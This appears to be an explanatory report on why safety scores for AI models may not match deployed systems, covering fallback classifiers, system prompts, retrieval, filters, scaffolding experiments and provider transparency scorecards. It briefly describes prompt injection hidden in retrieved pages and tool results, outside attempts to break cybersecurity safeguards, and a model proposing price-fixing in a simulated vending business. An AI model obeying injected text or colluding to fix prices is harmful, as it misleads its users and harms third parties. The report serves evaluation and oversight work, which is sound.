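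Fable returned on 1 July under the same name but with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The system card did not mention the new classifier. A copy from 22 July has change log entries for 11 and 25 June but none for it. The update was not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because Anthropic had announced it with a date and a model name. But someone who read only the card would have thought the June safeguards were still in place.

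*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable had got worse, saying it was more restricted on coding tasks and censored basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit the change Anthropic had announced, and the company confirmed that some routine coding would fall back to Opus. The biology complaints are harder to interpret, because Fable had sent most biology requests to Opus since its launch and Anthropic had announced no change there.

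The biology safeguards changed on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If 20% of the questions in a medical benchmark had triggered a fallback in June, a reduction of that size would lower the share to about 3%. The fallback model was now Opus 5.

The fallback model changed because the card's rule sends flagged requests in the apps to the most recent Opus model. Fable 5 is a pinned identifier, but its fallback in the apps works like an alias. When Anthropic releases a new Opus model, some answers under the name Fable 5 change even though Fable 5's weights do not.

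### How to read a mixed score

Let $a$ be the share of tasks that the main model solves, $b$ the share that the fallback solves, and $w$ the share of tasks that the classifier flags. If flagged tasks are no harder or easier than the rest, the named system solves

$$s = (1-w)\,a + w\,b.$$

Take a main model that solves 80% of tasks and a fallback that solves 10%. On a test where the classifier flags 60% of the tasks, the score is

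$$0.4 \times 80 + 0.6 \times 10 = 38\%.$$

On a test where it flags 1%, the score is

$$0.99 \times 80 + 0.01 \times 10 = 79.3\%.$$

The weights and the classifier are the same in both cases, so a score applies only to a stated mix of requests. Each additional percentage point of flagged tasks lowers the score by 0.7 points.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of Fable's missing cybersecurity score. If the classifiers flagged the Firefox tasks as often as the ExploitBench ones (99.3% of the time), Fable would produce a working attack in about 9.4% of attempts. This estimate ignores any head start Opus gets from work done before the flag.

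However, flagged tasks usually differ from the rest. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks involve hacking and the classifier flags exactly those. The main model would solve 54 of the 60 hacking tasks and 26 of the 40 others, again 80% overall. The fallback solves 6 of the 60. The named system then solves 26 + 6 = 32 tasks, so the simple formula's result of 38 is 6 points too high. To predict the score correctly, an evaluator needs the main model's results on unflagged tasks and the fallback's results on flagged ones.

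Anthropic tested the mixture directly in one part of the Fable 5 card, a follow-up to the main behavioural audit. The main audit consisted of about 2,900 simulated investigations of Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards. In the follow-up, which had about 440 investigations per model, another AI tried to get Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 to cooperate with misuse. All three ran behind the classifiers Anthropic was using in early June, and Fable had its normal fallback.

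Fable seemed less open to misuse than the other two models, and it fell back to Opus in over half of the test conversations. Anthropic reports that fewer than 5% of sessions in everyday use involved a fallback. This difference is expected because the test consisted of attempts at misuse, and it shows that results from one setting can't be assumed to hold in the other.

Fable did better than Opus even though it often used Opus. A mixture of two models can be safer than either one if each gets the requests it handles more safely, but Anthropic's test was too small and simple to show whether this was the reason. The result is for the early June classifiers, which Anthropic had changed by 1 July.

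The mixture doesn't matter for some tests. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business, and the model proposed fixing prices with its competitors. Anthropic notes in the card that nothing in the test triggered a fallback, so the behaviour came entirely from the weights that Fable shares with Mythos. Anthropic could add a similar note, with the share of flagged tasks, to every Fable score so that readers know which model or models produced it.

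The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a separate section on the impact of fallback behaviour in its main audit. Anthropic also changed the classifiers with this release. They cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and they let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. A fallback rate measured on Fable 5 in June is therefore out of date for Fable 5.1.

The two names still get different scores on ordinary benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to TechSpot. If the safeguards caused the whole gap and every flagged task counted as a failure, the classifiers would have had to flag about 8% of the tasks. If a fallback model solved 40% of the flagged tasks instead, that share would rise to about 24%. Variation between runs could also explain part of the gap, so the two scores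 alone can't show how often the safeguards intervened.

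## System prompts, retrieval, tools and safety filters

A served model's answers can change even when its weights stay the same. System prompts, retrieved documents and tool results add text to the model's input, and a safety filter can remove text from its output. Companies can change all four without retraining the model.

| Layer | Effect | Who can change it | Does the model identifier change? |
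|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Adds instructions ahead of the user's message | The provider in its own apps, the developer in the API | No |
| Retrieval | Adds passages from the web or a document collection | Whoever runs the index, and anyone who can edit a page in it | No |
| Tools | Add results and let the model act | The provider, the developer or the tool's operator | No |
| Safety filter | Blocks requests or answers | The provider, and any host or business that adds its own | No |

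A live web index changes constantly. The other layers can change as soon as somebody edits a file or a setting.

### What a system prompt can repair

For its June 2026 card, Anthropic tested Claude models through the API without a system prompt and again with the claude.ai system prompt. The table shows the share of long simulated conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

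| Model | Self-harm, no prompt | Self-harm, claude.ai | Child safety, no prompt | Child safety, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% | 89% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% | 92% | 85% |

On self-harm, Fable 5 did worst of the three models without the prompt and best with it. Its improvement is too large to be chance, even though the margins of error are wide (14 points either way for the 58% figure, which would fit a test of about 50 conversations). Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety with the claude.ai prompt, so instructions that help one model may not help another.

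Without the claude.ai system prompt, the model suggested substitutes for self-harm whose use clinicians dispute, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. It also gave people diagnoses they hadn't mentioned. Anthropic rewrote the prompt to discourage both behaviors, and they became less frequent. The prompt worked less well at stopping the model from validating self-harm as an effective way to cope, and Anthropic may address that in training.

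A business that builds on the API doesn't get these fixes unless it writes similar instructions, which Anthropic encourages it to do. For example, the claude.ai prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, but without that prompt the model may still recommend one that has closed.

The prompt also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless single requests, 0.49% compared with 0.01% without it. These tests used a "near-final" version of the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic describes the Fable results as a snapshot from early June, because prompts and classifiers differ between products and change on a different schedule from the models.

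### Grok's unauthorised prompt

One edit to a prompt can also make a chatbot much worse. For several hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok brought up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 3:15 that morning, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X, to make it give a specific response on a political topic.

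Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process. xAI promised to stop unreviewed edits, set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI did not clarify whether the 14 May edit was responsible. A public record of prompts on GitHub makes such questions easier to answer because readers can see what changed and when, but they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. The record did not prevent further problems, and in July 2025 xAI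 reversed more prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers.

### Retrieval and tools

A system with retrieval uses the user's question to search an index, ranks the passages it finds, and gives the model the top few along with the question. Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot how much notice to give before leaving. If the top passage comes from the 2024 handbook, the chatbot answers "four weeks". If someone adds the 2026 handbook to the index, or adjusts the ranking so that it comes first, the answer becomes "eight weeks". An evaluator who tested the chatbot before and after the change would get different results from the same model and system prompt.

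Retrieved text can also contain a prompt injection, a command that someone hides in a web page or document, hoping the model will obey it. OpenAI tests for this by planting hostile instructions in the output of search tools, connectors (links to services such as a user's email), and functions the model calls.

Such a test measures how often the model resists an attack once it has read one, but the search index affects how often it reads one. If 0.1% of searches return a hostile page and the model follows the page's instructions 2% of the time, an attack succeeds in 2 out of 100,000 searches. If a new search tool returns hostile pages ten times as often, successful attacks become ten times as common, although the model's test score hasn't changed.

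An evaluator can separate these effects by running the same questions without retrieval, then with a saved set of documents, and then with the live index. Any difference between the first two runs comes from adding documents, and any difference between the last two comes from changes in the documents or the search. A later team can also use the saved set to repeat the test after the web has changed.

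Changing a model's tools has similar effects. A search tool that starts returning summaries instead of full pages gives the model less information. A new tool can let the model act on a bad answer, for example by sending an email that it could previously only draft.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The program around a model can also make a product worse by accident. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which also affected two related products but not the API.

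On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. It announced the change inside the program and let users switch back, but most kept the new default.

The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later step. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd uses of tools.

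The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no problem. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

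Someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings would have gone through these states:

| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Reasoning bug | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4–25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March – 6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | High | No | No |
| 16–19 April | High | No | Yes |
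| From 20 April | High | No | No |

The table contains five configurations, all under a pinned identifier. They affected users unequally, because the bug only appeared in sessions that had been idle and some users had chosen their own effort setting. The combined effect looked to Anthropic like broad, inconsistent degradation, and at first neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug.

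Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to have more of its staff use the public version. Some employees had been using a build for testing new features, so their experience was a poor guide to what customers were getting.

### Filters that block

A filter changes what users get even if the model writes exactly the same text as before. If the model gives harmful help in a share $m$ of test cases, and the filter catches a share $c$ of those answers, harmful help reaches the user in a share

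$$h = m(1-c).$$

If the model fails on $m = 10\%$ of test requests and the filter catches $c = 90\%$ of those failures, failures on 1% of requests still reach the user. Loosening the filter so that $c$ falls to 80% doubles that rate to 2%, but a test of the model without the filter shows no change. Evaluators need to measure $c$ on the answers where the model failed, because a filter that mostly blocks requests the model would have refused anyway adds little protection, however many it blocks.

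Hosts and businesses can add their own filters. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, applies a default content filter to the OpenAI models it hosts, so it may block a request that goes through on OpenAI's API.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on tests for disallowed sexual content. OpenAI added a filter to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users, but it ran the tests without such safeguards, so the score doesn't show how much still gets through. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18. Two users can therefore get different answers from the same weights, depending on OpenAI's estimate of their age.

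Filters may also help explain why Sol did worse on self-harm in simulated conversations but not in live use. If the simulations left out production safeguards, as OpenAI's main content tests did, live users had protection that simulated users lacked. But the simulated users were deliberately difficult, and ordinary conversations might rarely reach the situations where Sol fails.

Testers don't always get the filter that the public will get. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard relies partly on a probe, and each model needs its own probe. In a public competition, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts to break a similar safeguard on Opus 4.8, and two succeeded, each on a single task. Fable 5 faced only about 2,000 attempts in a private competition, all unsuccessful. Anthropic believes the two sets of defences are similar but acknowledges that they are not identical.

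Changing a filter can delay attackers. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, found a way past an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. But Anthropic would have to repeat the old attacks on a new version to know whether any that had been blocked now worked again.

### Six models in four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much the program around a model affects its safety scores. The experiment used six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

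Each model answered largely the same questions in four set-ups. In the first, it answered directly. In the second, called ReAct, it could reason in steps and use a calculator, a notepad and a text search of its own prompt. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the draft answer, and the first copy could revise it. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, separate calls answered each part, and a final call combined the answers.

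The table shows the share of safe or correct answers, from 60,112 in total:

| Set-up | All four benchmarks | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | 83.5% | 33.8% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 84.4% | 34.1% |
| Critic | 75.0% | 87.6% | 36.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 64.2% | 34.2% |

Only map-reduce made a large difference overall, lowering the combined score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek lost 37.8 points, Opus 24.7 and GPT-5.2 23.9. The sycophancy average hardly changed because the models moved in opposite directions. Under map-reduce, Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

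Much of the loss under map-reduce has a mundane cause. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and when the model split a question up, the answer options usually got lost. The calls that answered the parts rarely saw them, although the last call did. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from the bias test and TruthfulQA. Opus had answered 189 safely or correctly in the direct set-up and 157 under map-reduce, and now managed 186, so it recovered

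$$\frac{186-157}{189-157} \approx 91\%$$

of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama none. The drop is real for anyone who runs these questions through this program, but it is weak evidence that the models became more willing to do harm.

The effect on safety also depends on how the program is built. LangChain, a popular toolkit, has a map-reduce chain that includes the original question in each separate call as well. On the same 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with that chain and 28 with Gringras's own version. Readers can therefore infer little about the likely effect on safety from a description such as "map-reduce agent".

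The wording of instructions had large effects too. In another experiment, the models always made the same four calls, but the instructions for reviewing the answer ranged from minimal to aggressive. The most aggressive warning about bias lowered accuracy on the bias test for all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral). The models became so cautious that they more often answered "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. Aggressive warnings about misconceptions raised scores on TruthfulQA, where Llama gained 18.7 points.

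The study itself ran into the naming problem when Gemini 2.5 Pro served 2,000 sycophancy answers that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro, and Gringras had to discard them. Another weakness is that Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested. Leaving it out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points. None of the set-ups retrieved outside documents, and Gringras cautions that the tiny effect of ReAct may not hold for agents that depend on such documents.

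Gringras proposes a scorecard with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each set-up. It would also record how the tests were done, for instance whether the scorers knew which set-up an answer came from. Next to each score would stand the "number needed to harm", a measure borrowed from medicine:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{|p_{\text{set-up}} - p_{\text{direct}}|}.$$

For map-reduce this is $1/0.073 \approx 14$, or one extra unsafe or wrong answer for every 14 questions. On TruthfulQA alone it is about 5. The formula ignores the sign, so an improvement of the same size gives the same number, and readers also need to know whether the change is a harm or an improvement.

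The scorecard deliberately has no overall score. Gringras estimated how reliably such a score would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.25 with an interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is so wide that an overall score could be nearly useless or quite good. With six models and effects that point in different directions, the separate cells are safer to rely on.

### One instruction, three models

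Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a more general argument. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the weights, $S$ the prompts, memory, retrieval, tools and interface, and $C$ the context, including the users and the people who oversee the system. Knowing $M$ doesn't determine $B$ unless $S$ and $C$ are fixed or make no difference. In their example, two medical systems use the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other first has to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of the model alone can't tell the two apart.

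Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined what 16 well-known benchmarks measure. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by pointing out uncertain claims. Only τ-bench measured, and only partly, whether users can steer how the model works. The researchers acknowledge that their categories come mostly from research on how people use computers. A list drawn from AI safety research would have revealed other gaps.

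One study tested whether system prompts affect answers in practice by giving three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four system prompts. Two people who did not know which system prompt was in use scored the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2. One system prompt told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainties and offer ways to check the answer. With it, Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping the user check the answer rose from 0.42 to 2.00. On the same measure, GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four system prompts, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest with the plain one.

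The test used only 12 main prompts per condition, too few to establish how these models behave in general. It also measured helpfulness for checking, not harm. But it fits the Sonnet 4.6 result on child safety. Both indicate that a company needs to retest a system prompt when moving it to a new model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues go too far when they treat evidence about the model as an upper bound on what a deployed system will achieve, because the rest of the system can improve a model's behavior as well as worsen it. Fable 5 handled 58% of self-harm conversations appropriately on its own and 96% with the claude.ai prompt.

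### The model or the whole system?

Developers have good reasons to test the bare model. The results are easier to compare between companies and over time because nobody has to reproduce a particular app. They also help show how much protection would remain if the safeguards failed. Anthropic ran its agent tests on Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards because a classifier that blocked a request would have hidden the model's own response. Mythos refused 90% of malicious requests in Claude Code, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had tested Fable instead, its filters might have hidden this decline.

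Some customers use the bare model: a developer who sends requests to the API without a system prompt gets something close to the 58% result, regardless of how the model behaves on claude.ai.

But most people use a complete system, and a test of the model alone can make that system look better or worse than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that only tests of the model are practical at scale, since every deployment is different. They reply that being easy to compare doesn't make a result valid for deployment, and propose that evaluators use a few standard set-ups that everyone can reproduce. They also argue that companies' usage data don't fill the gap, because figures such as clicks and completed tasks show whether the product meets the company's goals, but not whether users can tell when an answer is wrong.

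The two kinds of test are also hard to separate. Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests was meant to measure the model itself, but it ran with Claude Code's normal system prompt and tools. A different prompt might have given a different refusal rate. Every test uses some configuration, even if it is just an empty system prompt, so a score needs a description of that configuration whichever kind of test the evaluator favors.

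If the developer has the resources, it is best to test both with the same test prompts and date each result. The difference then shows how much of the safety depends on parts that the company can change quickly. Anthropic's paired results for the API and claude.ai come close to this. They would be more useful if Anthropic also identified the exact system prompt behind each score and repeated the tests when it changed that prompt, as it now plans to do for Claude Code.

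## What outsiders can trace from public documents

Outsiders who want to know whether a safety score applies to the system they are using have to rely on the company's published system cards, developer documentation, changelogs and terms of service. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a Silent Updates Scorecard that measures how much outsiders can learn from these documents. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

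One rater answered 29 questions about each provider, on topics such as model names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations. Four questions were specific to hosts. Abraham and Bucknall finalized the questions before scoring began. The scores are based on more than 270 rows of evidence, each with a web address, an access date and the exact passage. Where a page had changed, the rater used Internet Archive copies going back up to a year. The co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score, but did not score the providers again.

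### Good scores with a broken chain

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
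| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names a callable snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
| Gives outsiders a checkable path from an API response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish substantial safety results, so the missing links are not a sign that they skip testing. The content policy matters because it affects what counts as a failure. If a provider starts allowing a kind of story it used to forbid, an answer that failed last year's test may be acceptable today. All nine providers apply their policies to the whole service rather than to particular versions. A dated policy archive would be almost as useful as version-specific policies, since a reader could look up the rules in force on the day of the test.

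OpenAI had the highest total, with 23 of 37 points. The two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere, so its 22 points were out of 35, a slightly higher percentage. The average was 16.4 points, and Meta came last with 8.

These totals reveal little about the chain of custody because of how the points add up. The six questions on retiring old models are worth up to 12 points, since three of them ask for a number of days and score up to 3 points each. The last two rows of the table and the one on naming a callable snapshot are worth a single point each. A provider could fail all three and still score

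$$\frac{37-3}{37} \approx 92\%.$$

OpenAI and Meta both earned 4 of the 7 points for linking safety evaluations to deployed versions, although OpenAI's total score was almost three times Meta's.

The hosts' scores are even less informative because six of the seven got 3 out of 4. Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents, yet it gets the same score as hosts that offer no identifier as strong.

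### Following GPT-5 from a response to its card

Abraham and Bucknall checked whether each provider's latest safety report named a unique version, whether users could still call that version, and whether the methods were described in enough detail to repeat. Their main example is GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in the sample.

Suppose an auditor sends a request to gpt-5-2025-08-07 and gets a response that lists the same snapshot. The auditor has to trust OpenAI that this is accurate, but the name is at least specific. The auditor then checks the GPT-5 system card, which gives separate scores for different kinds of harmful content. The card lists these under "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", without a dated snapshot, so the auditor can't use public documents to link the scores to the snapshot in the response.

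The auditor could guess that gpt-5-2025-08-07 is the thinking model, since the date fits the launch, but still wouldn't know whether the scores came from that snapshot or a slightly earlier one, as some of o1's scores did. OpenAI could resolve this by adding one line to the card naming the snapshots.

Even with that line, the auditor would not know which revision of the usage policies applied during the tests, and could not check whether the weights, system prompt and filters behind the response matched the ones OpenAI evaluated.

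Repeating the tests is also difficult. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures about o3, gives no credit for reproducible risk evaluations. OpenAI had pointed to its public test code, but the scorers found that it did not seem to cover some of the risk tests, such as the simulated network attacks. The auditor also has little time left, because OpenAI is about to retire the snapshot.

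### Why Anthropic gets partial credit

Abraham and Bucknall credit only Anthropic with naming the snapshot it evaluated. In the Claude Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and its documentation ties the identifier claude-opus-4-7 to a single snapshot. A reader can therefore use the model name in a response to find the right card, which isn't possible for GPT-5.

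Anthropic deserves only partial credit because some of the scores for dangerous abilities in its system card are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. If three snapshots scored 40%, 55% and 50% and Anthropic released the last one, the card would show 55%, which customers couldn't expect to reproduce through the API. The scorecard has no half points for such questions, so Anthropic received the full point.

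Anthropic's zero for tracing an API response to its evaluation is less clearly deserved. Abraham and Bucknall define this as being able to *map* a response to the evaluation of the served snapshot using only public information. Anthropic arguably meets that definition for the results that come from the final snapshot. But when Abraham and Bucknall explain the zeros, they ask for a way to *verify* that the served system is identical to the evaluated one, which no provider offers. The "0 of 9" is best understood as a finding about this lack of proof. Scoring mapping and verification separately would have shown that outsiders can trace a response further with Anthropic's documents than with OpenAI's.

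Matching a model name to the correct system card still doesn't identify the rest of the served system. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing identifier. It doesn't define "configuration", but the term must cover less than the full served system, since routing and filters can still change. Anthropic also tells users that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of unexpected differences in a previously stable model. Someone who sees claude-opus-4-7 refuse more often therefore has a probable explanation, but doesn't know when the update happened or which component changed.

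The change log in a system card doesn't necessarily fill this gap. In the Opus 4.8 card, for example, Anthropic recorded a correction on 3 June 2026 from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". The correction helps readers interpret a result, but readers learn nothing from it about the served system.

### Terms that restrict testing

Outsiders can try to make up for missing documents by testing a model themselves, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms of service that may restrict such testing. Cohere forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", and Together AI, one of the hosts, also explicitly bans benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to compete with them, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

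Abraham and Bucknall score explicit bans and bans on building competing products the same way, which probably overstates the problem. An explicit ban covers even a university researcher who only wants to measure refusals, while the other kind most naturally covers companies that train their own models. If only explicit bans counted, the figure would be one of the nine providers instead of six of them.

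They argue that the risk is real because Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a competing-product clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct rival, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic would act against an academic. Researchers also regularly publish tests of these companies' models. Gringras's study, for example, included models from four of the five companies with indirect clauses. Still, published studies can't show how many researchers gave up after reading the terms, and a provider can end a long-running study by closing an account.

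The four providers with the highest totals (OpenAI, Cohere, Anthropic and Google) all impose one of these restrictions. Their customers get more documents than most but have less contractual freedom to check them.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. They point to similar protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

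A provider that knew about a test in advance could give the tester's account special treatment, so testers should notify the provider only after taking their measurements. A strict ban on commercial purposes would exclude paid auditors, who may be best equipped to do the work. The safe harbour would only permit testing, and would not require providers to disclose which snapshot produced the scores in the card.

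### How much the zeros prove

A zero in the scorecard means that the rater found no public evidence, not that the company has no records. Abraham and Bucknall caution that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Providers probably know much more than they publish. After its serving faults in 2025, Anthropic could work out what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers on each platform. A regulator with access to such records might be able to trace a model that the public can't.

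The rater could also have missed public evidence. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how often this happens in a larger project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. For six of the companies, the researchers gathered the information themselves and also had an AI agent search for it. The agent found relevant material they had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, though it also missed things and returned false leads. After all 13 companies saw their draft scores and responded, the scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. Some of that increase may reflect new disclosures rather than missed ones. Abraham and Bucknall do not report giving the providers a similar chance to respond.

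The scorecard's reliance on one rater adds more uncertainty. In the index, two people independently scored every indicator and disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores, or 10.6%. At that rate, a second rater would have disagreed on about 27 of the scorecard's 257 applicable provider scores, or three per provider. This estimate is rough because the index uses different questions, but it still makes the order of OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic uncertain, since they are at most three points apart.

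The paper also gives two different figures in one sentence for how many providers document changes in the behaviour of individual versions, four of nine in words and 3/9 in brackets. Meta scored low partly because its API was behind a waiting list for some of the study, so the rater could not check several criteria directly.

The zeros that apply to all nine providers are more reliable than the rankings. Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages, software references and system card appendices for exceptions, and recorded the near misses. A provider that had built a way to verify its served model would also have good reason to advertise it. But many of the provider documents they cite were accessed in May 2026, so the results describe that spring better than they describe August, when the paper appeared.

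### The Stanford index and changes since August

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is the closest comparison. Its latest edition, from December 2025, covers topics ranging from training data to water use. The average score fell to 41 out of 100, from 58 the year before, although the researchers had made many indicators stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

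Companies in the index did fairly well on documenting releases and updates, earning 69% of the points in that category compared with 32% for risks. All 13 had a change log, but at least six, including DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI, had no published versioning protocol. Those four received credit on the scorecard for putting versions in their model names, so a version number doesn't always come with a published rule about what it means.

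The index is more positive than the scorecard partly because none of its 100 indicators covers whether the developer links an evaluation to a served version. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) required a fixed version number to come with a guarantee that the model would not change. In 2025, a company could earn the point by explaining how it labels, updates and retires versions and informs users. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI full credit for o3's versioning protocol, change log and risk evaluation, even though these do not establish a chain of custody. The evidence for the protocol included an older OpenAI blog post promising not to make changes to pinned models "that impact the outputs". Companies get credit for publishing such a promise, but the index does not test whether they keep it.

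The index is stricter than the scorecard on safety results. Wan and colleagues found that only four of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at launch, and that only IBM's risk evaluation was reproducible. According to the scorecard, seven of nine providers publish safety numbers. The two studies also reach different verdicts on Meta's Llama 4. The scorecard counts any quantitative safety metrics, while the index requires results for most of the risks the company says it considered.

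The providers' pages show little change since August 2026. In late November, Anthropic's documentation still allowed the system around the weights to change under the same identifier, and OpenAI and DeepSeek handled their autumn alias updates much as they had earlier ones. The most useful step was OpenAI's September notice recommending that users rerun their image evaluations after the bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

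## Detecting a change by querying the model

Outsiders who can't trace a served model through documents can send a fixed set of questions to its endpoint, the address at which one provider or host serves one model. A statistical summary of the answers is called a behavioural fingerprint. If the fingerprint changes, something in the served system has probably changed too.

Comparing single answers doesn't work, because the same weights can answer a question differently even at temperature zero. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of two small open models at that setting, and no host's answers exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

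Testers compare the distribution of an endpoint's answers with that of a reference. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the endpoint. The test assumes that $P = Q$ for every prompt in the test set, and flags the endpoint if the observed answers would be very unlikely under that assumption. Its false-alarm rate is how often it flags an endpoint when $P = Q$, and its power is how often it flags one when they differ.

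Testers need different data to compare an endpoint's answers with, depending on what they want to know. They need the endpoint's earlier answers to tell whether it has changed, answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model to tell whether the endpoint runs that model, and fingerprints of all the plausible candidates to tell which model it actually runs. These tests can give different results. For example, a host that has served a 4-bit copy since launch will show no change, although it never served the original weights.

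### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem this statistical form and applied it to hosts of Meta's Llama models. They measure the gap between two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2E[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent answers from the reference, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the endpoint, and $k$ scores how similar two answers are. The first term is the average similarity among reference answers, the second is the average similarity among endpoint answers, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. If answers resemble their own group more than the other one, the result is positive.

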